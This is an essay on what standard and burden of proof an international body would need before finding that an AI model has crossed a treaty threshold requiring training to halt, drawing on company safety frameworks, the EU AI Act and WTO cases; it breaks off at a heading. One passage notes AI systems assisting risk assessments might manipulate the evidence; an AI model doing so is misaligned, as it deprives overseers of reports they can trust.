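# Standards of proof in international courts and tribunals as models for AI trigger findings

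## What would an AI trigger finding decide, and what is a standard of proof?

A trigger finding is a formal decision that an AI system has reached a capability at which an international agreement requires training to halt. No treaty now in force provides for one. Several draft treaties do, and they set out in some detail which computers inspectors would watch and who could order a halt. They give much less detail about evidence, particularly about how sure the deciding body must be before it orders a halt.

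International courts, trade panels, arbitral tribunals and United Nations inquiries routinely decide questions such as whether a state committed genocide or an official took a bribe, often when they cannot reach witnesses and one side holds most of the documents. A body's standard of proof is the level of certainty it requires to make such a finding. Their rules are the nearest existing models for an AI trigger finding, although nobody designed them for questions about software.

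### Two draft pause clauses

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would rely on a network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. The institutes would oversee any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They or other public bodies would test it during development, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. The institutes "should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk", whether from loss of human control, some other malfunction or malicious use. If they "determine" that a model does pose such a risk, the states in the treaty should make sure its development pauses.

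Those two sentences leave a gap. Suppose the institutes test a model and are still unsure about it. They are not convinced that it is safe, but they have not determined that it is dangerous, so no state has a clear duty to act. Many real cases would probably fall into this gap. Scholefield and colleagues don't say how certain the institutes must be for either verb to apply.

The Existential Risk Observatory, the nonprofit behind the idea, came closer to giving a number in an earlier article, *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024). The article leaves the safety institutes to decide how close to loss of control is too close. It also suggests that laboratories could keep building general systems if they show a regulator that the risk of losing control is below, say, 0.002% a year, a figure it takes from nuclear reactors. That figure limits the risk but doesn't specify how sure the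 regulator must be that a laboratory's estimate is right. If the regulator only half believed an estimate of 0.001%, the limit wouldn't settle whether the laboratory could continue.

The other proposal is a draft treaty that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The treaty would set up an International Superintelligence Agency. Under *Article IV*, states would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, a computer's single arithmetic steps) and report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to the agency in advance. The agency could monitor these runs. If monitoring "indicates worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it could pause a run, or a whole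 class of runs, until it deems the training safe.

The drafters don't define "worrisome", and "indicates" is the clause's only word about evidence. *Article X* of the same draft has firmer wording, requiring the agency to have "credible information" before it inspects a suspected site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a later and fuller version from MIRI, requires "credible evidence" before one state may sabotage or bomb another's AI hardware. Its list of definitions covers neither phrase. A drafter could reasonably want less proof for pausing a training run than for an air strike, but if that was the intention, it isn't written in either text.

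The book's treaty also leaves unclear who has to be sure. *Article III* provides for a technical secretariat and a 15-member Executive Council that takes most decisions by majority, while the pause clause mentions only the agency as a whole. Even under a majority rule, each member could decide for itself how much evidence is enough to vote yes. Scher and colleagues keep the pause clause but give the power to order a pause to a Coalition Technical Body, whose decisions the United States and China can each veto. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the same two-country council, which acts by unanimous consensus. A pause would then need as much evidence as the more reluctant government demanded, and that could easily be the one whose own company is doing the training.

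### Counting operations and judging capability

Both drafts combine the capability trigger with a limit on training compute, the total number of operations that go into training a model. A breach of the compute limit is much easier to prove, because compute comes close to being a measurement:

total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

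Scher and colleagues work through the calculation for 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the chips together perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in about two years. An inspector with access to the site can check every number in that calculation, and a developer can estimate the total before training begins.

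Some ambiguity remains about how to count computation. An 8-bit operation is less work than a 16-bit one, so Scher and colleagues count either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw total, whichever is higher. Specialists also disagree about whether to include the computation used to improve a model after its initial training. Negotiators can settle both questions in advance by agreeing on a counting rule. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and argue that numerical caps prevent quarrels over what qualitative words mean. The book's *Article II* goes further and requires everyone to assume that unauthorised development in breach of the limits aims at superintelligence, so the agency need only prove the breach, not the purpose.

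This is one reason so many proposals use compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) sets out a "pause button" for training runs above a critical compute threshold, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes a cap on training compute. Choosing a threshold is harder than checking whether a training run exceeds it. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposed international thresholds differ by a factor of 10,000, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

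The weakness of a compute limit is that it restricts dangerous capabilities only indirectly. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, and MIRI suspects that the true rate is faster. At the estimated rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now would produce a model as capable as one trained with nine times as much compute today. MIRI would rather limit capability directly, but it settles for compute because nobody can know what a model can do until it exists, and by then the model may be impossible to contain.

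### The parts of a trigger finding

Finding a compute breach requires answering roughly one question of fact, while finding that a capability trigger has been met requires answering at least four questions, each with a different kind of evidence.

The body would have to establish what the tested model can do, mainly through capability evaluations, which test abilities such as planning a cyberattack or answering questions about dangerous biology. Scholefield and colleagues discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, since answering biology questions is very different from helping a novice make a weapon. Righetti would prefer tests whose results alone could persuade a sceptical policymaker. His hypothetical example is a randomised controlled trial of whether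 non-experts could create a bioweapon.

The tests may also be unreliable. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can shift a model's score considerably, and nobody can list in advance every dangerous ability or every situation in which it might matter. Britain's institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. Developers know their own models best and may get stronger performance from them, but they have an interest in a reassuring result. A low score from a developer's own test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same score from an outside team with full access.

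A halt prevents further training, so the finding will often include a forecast of what that training would produce. This is probably the hardest part to prove. The usual forecasting method relies on "scaling laws", regular relationships between training compute and a statistical measure of how badly a model predicts text, and MIRI explains why it falls short. To predict real abilities from that measure, someone must tie it to a benchmark and then show that the benchmark reflects the real task. The method also assumes that algorithms and data stay the same, but both have been improving quickly. Testing today's model more thoroughly helps only a little with these problems.

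Finally, the body must decide whether the facts meet the treaty's definition. Scher and colleagues define artificial superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Laboratories can't test for that ability by letting a model try, so the body would have to infer it from lesser abilities. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty uses the phrase "unacceptable risk", which also requires a value judgement. Evidence might show that a model broke into a test network in seven attempts out of ten, but a standard of proof can't settle whether a society should accept the resulting risk. Companies and governments that set their own AI thresholds already face this mixture of fact and judgement.

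### Four terms from the law of evidence

A dispute over a rental deposit shows how the basic terms differ. A landlord keeps a tenant's deposit because of a burn in the carpet, the tenant says the burn was there before they moved in, and an adjudicator has to decide.

The **standard of proof** is how convinced the adjudicator must be before treating a fact as established. In *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ*, a doctoral thesis from Lund University, Bills (2025) calls it a "decisional threshold". If the adjudicator need only think it more likely than not that a tenant burned the landlord's carpet, the standard is fairly low. If the adjudicator must have no reasonable doubt, the standard is very high, and some landlords with honest claims will lose.

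The **burden of proof** determines who loses if the fact is not established. If the only photographs are too blurred to show anything, the landlord loses, because the landlord made the claim. The same rule applies in graver cases. The law and policy site Just Security explained that, in The Gambia's genocide case against Myanmar, the judges would have had to reject the claim if The Gambia had produced no evidence. They would not have had to accept it just because Myanmar stayed silent.

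The **burden of production** is the duty to bring forward evidence on a point, and it can pass from one side to the other. Suppose the landlord produces a clear photograph of the unmarked carpet, dated the day the tenant moved in. The tenant must then produce evidence in reply or expect to lose. But the burden of proof stays with the landlord, who still loses if the tenant's answer leaves the adjudicator undecided.

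The **standard of review** governs how closely one body re-examines another's judgement. If the tenant appeals, the appeal officer might judge the photographs afresh or ask only whether a sensible adjudicator could have reached that decision. A council that receives a safety institute's test results would face the same choice.

A standard of proof also distributes the risk of error, as Bills stresses. A body that makes trigger findings can err by stopping training when the capability is absent (a false halt) or by letting training continue when the capability is present (a missed trigger). If it demands stronger proof, it will make fewer false halts but miss more triggers, and only better evidence reduces both.

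The estimated probability of a fact is separate from the amount of evidence supporting the estimate. Bills takes this point from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who observed that new evidence may raise or lower the probability of a conclusion but in either case gives it a more substantial basis. An institute might think that a model probably has some dangerous ability after three tests or after three hundred, but most people would rather halt an industry on the basis of three hundred.

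### Who uses which standard

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague is the UN's main court and decides disputes between states. The International Criminal Court (ICC), in the same city, tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Panels of the World Trade Organization (WTO) hear complaints that a member government has broken trade rules, and an Appellate Body reviewed their legal reasoning until it had too few members to hear cases. Investment tribunals, usually three arbitrators appointed for a single case, rule on claims by foreign investors against states. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg hears disputes under the UN's maritime convention, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints that states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights.

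UN commissions of inquiry and fact-finding missions investigate alleged violations and report on them, but they are not courts and cannot convict anyone or bind a state. Political organs such as the Human Rights Council create many of them, and the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights can also send missions, as the International Peace Institute (2017) notes. Aksenova and Bergsmo stress that these missions and criminal trials apply different standards. A trial has to establish one person's guilt, while a mission's aims depend on its mandate.

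The table runs from the least demanding standard to the most demanding.

| Standard | Rough meaning | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | The right that a party claims could well exist | ICJ and the law of the sea tribunal, before ordering provisional measures (binding interim orders) |
| Reasonable grounds to believe | The evidence would lead a sensible person to think that it happened | Most UN inquiries; ICC, for arrest warrants |
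| Substantial grounds to believe | Solid evidence supports the charge | ICC, for sending a case to trial |
| Balance of probabilities | More likely than not | Most investment tribunals; ICJ, in some boundary disputes |
| Convincing evidence | Clearly more than merely likely | ICJ, in many disputes over a state's responsibility |
| Fully conclusive evidence | The judges are fully convinced | ICJ, for genocide and other charges of exceptional gravity |
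| Beyond reasonable doubt | No doubt remains that has a reason behind it | ICC, for convictions; European Court of Human Rights, in its own version |

The order is approximate because lawyers disagree about whether the last two rows differ at all, and plausibility concerns legal rights more than facts. The choice of standard can also greatly affect how often a court makes a finding. Opinio Juris' *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ* (2026) describes the "fully conclusive" standard as part of a structure that makes findings of genocide rare. The table omits WTO panels because they use the prima facie case, meaning evidence and argument that suffice to win a point unless the other side answers them. That concept determines when the other side must reply, and it has no settled place on a scale of certainty.

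States wrote the ICC's three standards into its founding treaty, but the ICJ's standards do not appear in its Statute, which contains very little about evidence. The Statute allows the judges to ask for documents and appoint experts. If one side fails to appear, they must "satisfy" themselves that the other's claim is well founded in fact and law, which implies a threshold but doesn't specify one. The judges admit almost any evidence and then decide how much weight to give it, whereas a court with a jury would exclude some of it first. In a 1986 judgment, after the United States had stopped taking part in a case that Nicaragua had brought against it, the Court said it had "freedom in estimating the value of the various elements of evidence".

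National law can't easily fill the gap. English-speaking systems tend to express the standard of proof as a likelihood, while many continental European systems express it as the judge's inner conviction. Bills thinks people overstate this contrast, but it has prevented a common rule from emerging. The ICJ has therefore built its standards one judgment at a time. Its wording varies from case to case, and the court often refers only to "sufficient" evidence.

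Bills still finds a pattern in this practice, with the Court most cautious where the interests of the states before it are most sensitive. If negotiators adopted either pause clause as it stands, the deciding body would have to develop its own standard in much the same way, during a live dispute over a particular model, when every government involved already knew which answer it wanted.

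## How do companies and governments now decide that an AI threshold has been crossed?

Companies and governments already decide whether AI models have crossed dangerous thresholds, and their wording implies standards of proof even where they name none. AI companies apply rules they wrote themselves, usually called frontier safety frameworks. The European Union has put a threshold into law. The United States government published no test when it forced a company to withdraw two models in June 2026.

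### The ASL-3 decision

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy pairs dangerous capabilities with the safeguards they require and groups those safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the first time it had used that level. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic science or engineering education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

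According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model before Opus 4, was far enough below the threshold to stay at level 2, but it had improved on tasks that stand in for parts of weapons work. The company decided to prepare level 3 safeguards for its next most advanced model, even if they had not proved necessary by then. Opus 4 did clearly better on the stand-in tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers said it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, improved less and didn't come near the threshold.

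This evidence did not show that Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon, and Anthropic said it had "not determined" whether the model needed level 3 safeguards. It activated them because it "could not rule out the need" for them, kept testing, and reserved the right to return to level 2. In the same report, Anthropic made a much firmer finding that Opus 4 did not need level 4, as its policy required for any model released under level 3.

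The duty to rule a capability out dates from October 2024, when Anthropic revised its policy. The first version had relied on tests chosen in advance, with a safety buffer between the tested model and the danger point. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that the revision replaced those tests with "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from Capability Thresholds". Anthropic reasoned that preset tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to establish how large the buffer should be.

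In May 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4 with filters that block a narrow range of material on biological weapons and with tighter security around the model's files. If Opus 4 did not need these safeguards, the consequences of the mistake were fairly small. Some legitimate users met needless refusals, and the company paid for a moderate amount of extra computing. Stopping a training run on the same evidence would have cost far more, so the decision is a good precedent for adding safeguards as a precaution but a weaker one for halting training.

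### Ruling in and ruling out

Tests for a dangerous capability can show that a model has it, show that the model lacks it, or be inconclusive. An inconclusive result favors the developer if the rule requires action only after someone proves the capability is present, but counts against the developer if the rule requires action unless someone proves the capability is absent.

Suppose a panel thinks there is a 40% chance that a model has the capability, and it needs at least 90% confidence to make any finding. If the rule restricts the model only when the panel finds that it has the capability, the model goes ahead. If the rule restricts the model unless the panel finds that it lacks the capability, the restriction applies, because the panel is only 60% confident that it does. A drafter could use either rule to close the gap that the Conditional AI Safety Treaty leaves when the institutes are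 still unsure about a model.

One convincing demonstration can prove that a model has a capability. To prove that it lacks one, testers must argue that their tests were hard enough and that they drew out the model's best performance, because a low score may only mean that they prompted it badly. In its 2024 revision, Anthropic therefore told evaluators to match the effort they would expect from a real adversary.

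A rule that applies unless testers can rule out a dangerous capability gets stricter as models improve. Easy tests can clear a weak model because it fails them, but stronger models pass, and testers must then turn to slow, expensive studies. Anthropic observed in the ASL-3 report that models near a threshold take longer to assess. The rule could eventually apply to every leading model. That may be tolerable if it triggers a filter on biology questions, but if it triggers a halt, a conditional pause would become close to a general ban. Some supporters of a treaty would welcome that, though a government that had agreed to a conditional pause might not.

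### Precaution at OpenAI, early warning at Google DeepMind

*AI and Biological Risk*, which compares the companies' evaluations, notes that OpenAI checks whether its models reach "High" or "Critical" capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines a High model as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model as one that could open unprecedented routes. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks, as High for biology and chemistry. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was taking a precautionary approach.

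"Definitive evidence" would rank near the top of any scale of proof. OpenAI acted on less, as Anthropic had two months earlier, and in both cases the result was more safeguards on a released product. A finding of Critical capability has heavier consequences, because the 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. If OpenAI took the same precautionary approach to that finding, it would stop work over a capability that nobody had demonstrated. The framework also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

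Google DeepMind separates early warnings from findings that a model has crossed a threshold. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and sets alert thresholds below them, so that a model should trigger an alert before it reaches the level itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered one of these alerts for cyberattacks in 2025. Google DeepMind reported that the model had not reached the critical level but that a revised version might within the next few months. In response, the company tested more often and sped up work on safeguards. An alert is easy to prove because it requires a test score above a set threshold, but whoever sets that threshold must still guess how fast models will improve over the next few months.

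### What happened to the promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy came closest to a self-imposed trigger. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's statement that the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if capabilities grew faster than the company's safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when the company made the ASL-3 decision, still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

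Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, announced in February (Anthropic, 2026), dropped the unilateral commitment. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weaker safeguards, the world may end up less safe. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite pointed out that the company could always revise its promises, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

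In early December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, as its current policy. That version keeps some duties to delay, which depend on evidence about competitors. If Anthropic has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If Anthropic has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it must match their safety measures and delay until it does.

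So the policy requires the developer to resolve doubt about its model by making the "strong argument", but removes the duty to delay when there is doubt about competitors. Competitors keep their work secret, and Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough to tell whether either scenario applies. It adds that it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too. A treaty that bound every leading developer would make doubt about competitors matter much less, if inspectors could tell whether each one was complying.

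### A threshold met by expectation

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research and development, the point at which AI takes over or dramatically speeds up AI research. Its policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. Models could become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company could "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate.

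Doubling the rate means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in an ordinary year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so the doubled rate is an 81-fold gain in a single year. Anthropic compares the rate of progress with both the rate it would have expected without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it saw before such help.

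The definition also mixes standards of proof. The company may either observe the doubling or expect it. Automation need only be a "plausible" cause of a substantial part of the change, but a continued trend must seem "likely" to produce still greater acceleration. A lawyer would probably ask why the cause of the speed-up needs less proof than its future course.

Outside reviewers had already disagreed about whether the threshold was met. The company's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it "plausible" that the company's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of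 the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought the models had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation and read only the public report.

On 10 November Anthropic told American financial regulators, in an amended share prospectus, that it had met the threshold. It based this finding on its expectations for future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner explains that both statements can be true, because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns where the company's research is heading.

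There is good reason to allow findings of this kind, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is done, and a body that waited for them would act late. But a forecast is hard for anyone else to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Much of that evidence was ambiguous even to people who had seen it. Zinner adds that the prospectus doesn't specify which future models the company has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

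METR has also judged whether an argument was good enough, which is closer to what a court does. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the company's February 2026 case that the risk from automated research was very low, and concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. The current policy recommends "very high evidentiary standards" once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, because those systems might by then be able to manipulate the evidence.

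Anthropic can also change the threshold. In July it specified that the threshold is not met if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes and overall progress stays level. One critic's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, predicts that leading laboratories will modify or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a seemingly harmless way, but will act on an obviously risky model even if it stays technically below the threshold. Anthropic declared its threshold met four months after the July change, which is some evidence against the first part of that prediction.

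Meeting the threshold calls for stronger security, closer monitoring and outside review, but does not by itself stop training. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did announce a delay of at least six weeks in training its latest model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no specific security incident or concern prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the step as a pause in general release, which differs from a pause in training. Amodei also called for laws that would block the training or deployment of models at certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

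### The European Union's presumption

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the European Commission needs no evidence about weapons or loss of control. The Act classes such a model as one with "systemic risk". The provider must then test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, but may continue training it.

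Under Article 52, providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will meet it. With the notice they may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The computing total is enough for the classification to stand unless the provider persuades the Commission otherwise. The word "exceptionally" suggests that the drafters expected few providers to succeed, but Article 52 doesn't specify how much substantiation is sufficient. Anthropic also resolved doubt in favour of stricter treatment in its ASL-3 decision, though there the company was judging its own model.

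A model below 10²⁵ FLOP can also enter the class. The Commission may designate one on its own initiative, using criteria such as benchmark results and numbers of users, or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel may send an alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the class. The alert must be "duly reasoned" and describe the relevant facts. Suspicion is a low standard, and most UN inquiries use a higher one, reasonable grounds to believe. A low standard suits an alert because its main effect is to make the Commission look more closely.

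The Act requires stronger evidence for some later steps. Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, on the sole condition that the step be "necessary and appropriate". The wording about evidence is therefore least specific for the most severe measure. A provider that wants a designation removed must wait six months and then present "objective, detailed and new reasons", so the designation still stands if the evidence leaves doubt.

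### The American order of June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals. Anthropic had widely released Fable, a limited version of Mythos, that week, but had kept Mythos itself to a small group because of cybersecurity fears. The directive covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic employees (Chen, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*, 2026). Anthropic said it could ensure compliance only by disabling both models for every customer (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026).

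The legal basis was export control. American rules have long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which would explain the directive's reach. The main export control statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of government agencies. If the Commerce Department relied on that statute, a judge would have had little power to review whether the evidence supported the order.

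The public saw almost no evidence. Anthropic said the directive did not specify the national security concerns, and the Commerce Department did not immediately comment, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Two days later, an unnamed senior official attributed the directive to the company's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities, which the official said had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). This was more a complaint about the company's conduct than a finding about what the models could do. Neither the directive, as Anthropic described it, nor the official's explanation gave a standard of proof.

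The department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but objected in a statement carried by AP that this requires "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an order for voluntary government vetting of advanced models before release.

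### What rival states would still need

Companies and governments have acted before anyone proved a dangerous capability, mostly when the measure was mild or easy to reverse, such as a filter, a reporting duty or a withdrawal that lasted 18 days. They have also kept control of the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one designated officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and in June a US department answered to nobody outside its own government.

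Rival states could not rely on each other in that way. If an international body told a Chinese laboratory to stop training because of an unexplained security concern, the Chinese government would suspect an American motive. The US government would be just as suspicious if the laboratory were in California. The body would need to give reasons that both governments could check, so both would need to see the sort of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report. The body would also need a rule for lifting a halt. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that countries harmonise their "standards of evidence" to avoid a race to the bottom, but it doesn't propose a common standard.

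Governments would also disagree about whether the body has to establish that a capability is present or that it is absent. A government whose companies are ahead has reason to insist on proof that the capability is present, while one whose companies are behind gains from a rule that stops the leader whenever doubt remains. They would agree most easily before either side knows whose model will be reviewed first.

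## Who has to prove that the threshold was crossed?

International courts share the starting rule that whoever asserts a fact must prove it. An inspecting body that asserts a model has crossed a threshold therefore has to prove it, and the developer can win without proving anything. The WTO's Appellate Body explained the rule in 1997 by saying it was hard to see how any system of courts could work if "the mere assertion of a claim might amount to proof".

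Whichever side makes an assertion must prove it. A government that breaks an ordinary trade rule but relies on an exception, such as the one for protecting health, must prove that the exception applies. Similarly, a developer that admitted its model had a dangerous capability but claimed an exemption for defensive research would have to prove that the exemption applied.

### The order of proof in a trade dispute

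The Appellate Body made the remark in a 1997 WTO case, *United States – Measure Affecting Imports of Woven Wool Shirts and Blouses from India* (*US – Wool Shirts and Blouses*). In July 1995 the United States had limited imports of these goods from India. A transitional agreement on textiles let governments impose such limits temporarily if rising imports had seriously damaged their own industry or threatened to.

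India argued that the power to limit imports was an exception to the normal rules, so the United States had to justify using it. The United States replied that India, as the complainant, had to make its case first. It warned that, on India's theory, every special right for developing countries would become an exception that those countries had to prove. The Appellate Body agreed that India had to make its case first. It treated the power as part of a negotiated balance between importing and exporting countries, so India had to show that the United States had misused it.

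The Appellate Body then described how proof should proceed:

1. The complainant brings evidence and argument for its claim. If they are strong enough, it has made a prima facie case.
2. That case raises a presumption that the claim is true.
3. The respondent must answer, and "will fail unless it adduces sufficient evidence to rebut the presumption".

The Appellate Body declined to say how much evidence raises a presumption, because the amount varies with the rule and the case. India had presented enough evidence, and the United States could not disprove the claim, so India won. The appeal did not affect the shirt trade, because India had already won before the panel and the United States had withdrawn the limit in November 1996. But later panels followed the Appellate Body's order of proof.

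The case also shows that the burden of proof can depend on how a treaty arranges its clauses. Suppose one treaty bans all large training runs but exempts models that lack a dangerous capability, while another permits large runs unless the model has that capability. If everyone knew all the facts, the two treaties would stop the same models. When the facts are in doubt, a tribunal could read the first treaty as requiring the developer to prove that its model lacks the capability, and the second as requiring the inspecting body to prove that the model has it. Negotiators should therefore state in the treaty who bears the burden, because a tribunal might otherwise infer it from the structure of a sentence.

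### Experts, refusals and unequal information

Three later trade disputes refined this order of proof, and each raises a problem that an AI inspectorate would meet.

In *Japan – Agricultural Products II* (1999), the United States challenged Japan's precautions against the codling moth, a fruit pest. Japan made exporters prove that their fumigation worked on each variety of a fruit. Drawing on answers from scientific experts, the panel found that Japan could instead have measured how much of the gas each variety absorbed. The Appellate Body reversed that finding because the United States had never argued for this alternative. A panel may use experts to understand the evidence and arguments before it, but not to make a party's case. The United States still won the dispute on another ground, that Japan's requirement lacked sufficient scientific evidence.

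This rule would fit badly with a body that tests models, accuses developers and decides the outcome. The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* comes close to creating such a body, since it lets a single agency monitor a training run and pause it. A treaty could instead have the agency's technical staff present the case and its council decide it. Even then, a strict version of the trade rule would be unwise. When a government chooses to drop an argument in a trade dispute, usually only its own exporters suffer. If the agency's experts noticed a dangerous ability that nobody had alleged, the council should be able to consider it, provided the developer was told and had time to reply.

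In *Canada – Aircraft* (1999), Brazil claimed that Canada was illegally subsidising exports of regional jets. The panel asked Canada for details of how its export credit agency had financed a sale to an American airline, and Canada refused, citing business confidentiality. The Appellate Body held that governments have a duty to answer such requests. If they refuse, a panel may draw an adverse inference, which means concluding that the missing information would have hurt the party that withheld it. The Appellate Body regarded this as ordinary reasoning from the facts, not as a punishment.

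The panel did not draw the inference against Canada, and the Appellate Body let that decision stand. It said that it might well have drawn the inference in the panel's place, but that the choice belonged to the panel, which had not clearly misused its discretion. Withholding evidence is therefore risky but sometimes worthwhile. The Appellate Body also allowed panels to request information before the complainant has made a prima facie case, since they may need that information to judge whether there is one. Ahmad and Malkawi's *The burden and order of proof in WTO claims* describes a stricter order, in which the complainant must make its case before the panel can call on the other side.

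AI developers would have similar reasons to refuse, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence. A treaty would need a secure way to show confidential material to inspectors. Otherwise, the council could not tell whether a company was protecting a trade secret or hiding a bad result. The council should also limit its inferences to what the missing evidence would have covered. If a developer withholds the logs of a cyberattack test, the council might reasonably conclude that the model did well on that test, but the missing logs are almost no evidence of whether it could help someone make biological weapons.

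In *EC – Sardines* (2002), the European Communities reserved the name "sardines" for one species of fish, so Peru could not sell its Pacific species there under that name. An international food standard would have let Peru use the name with a qualifying word, and trade rules required governments to follow such standards unless they were ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. The panel made the European Communities prove that the standard was unsuitable, partly because they knew their own aims best. The Appellate Body instead placed the burden on Peru, holding that the burden of proof does not depend on how hard it is for a party to collect information. Peru still won, with evidence that European consumers did not link the word only to the European species.

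The Appellate Body could put the burden of proof on Peru partly because Peru had other ways to get information. Trade rules entitled Peru to ask the Europeans to explain their regulation, and it could learn more during the case. An AI inspectorate would have no such access to information unless the treaty provided it. If a developer could lawfully withhold its model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its logs, and the inspectorate still had to prove what the model could do, few trigger findings would succeed.

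### Does the burden really shift?

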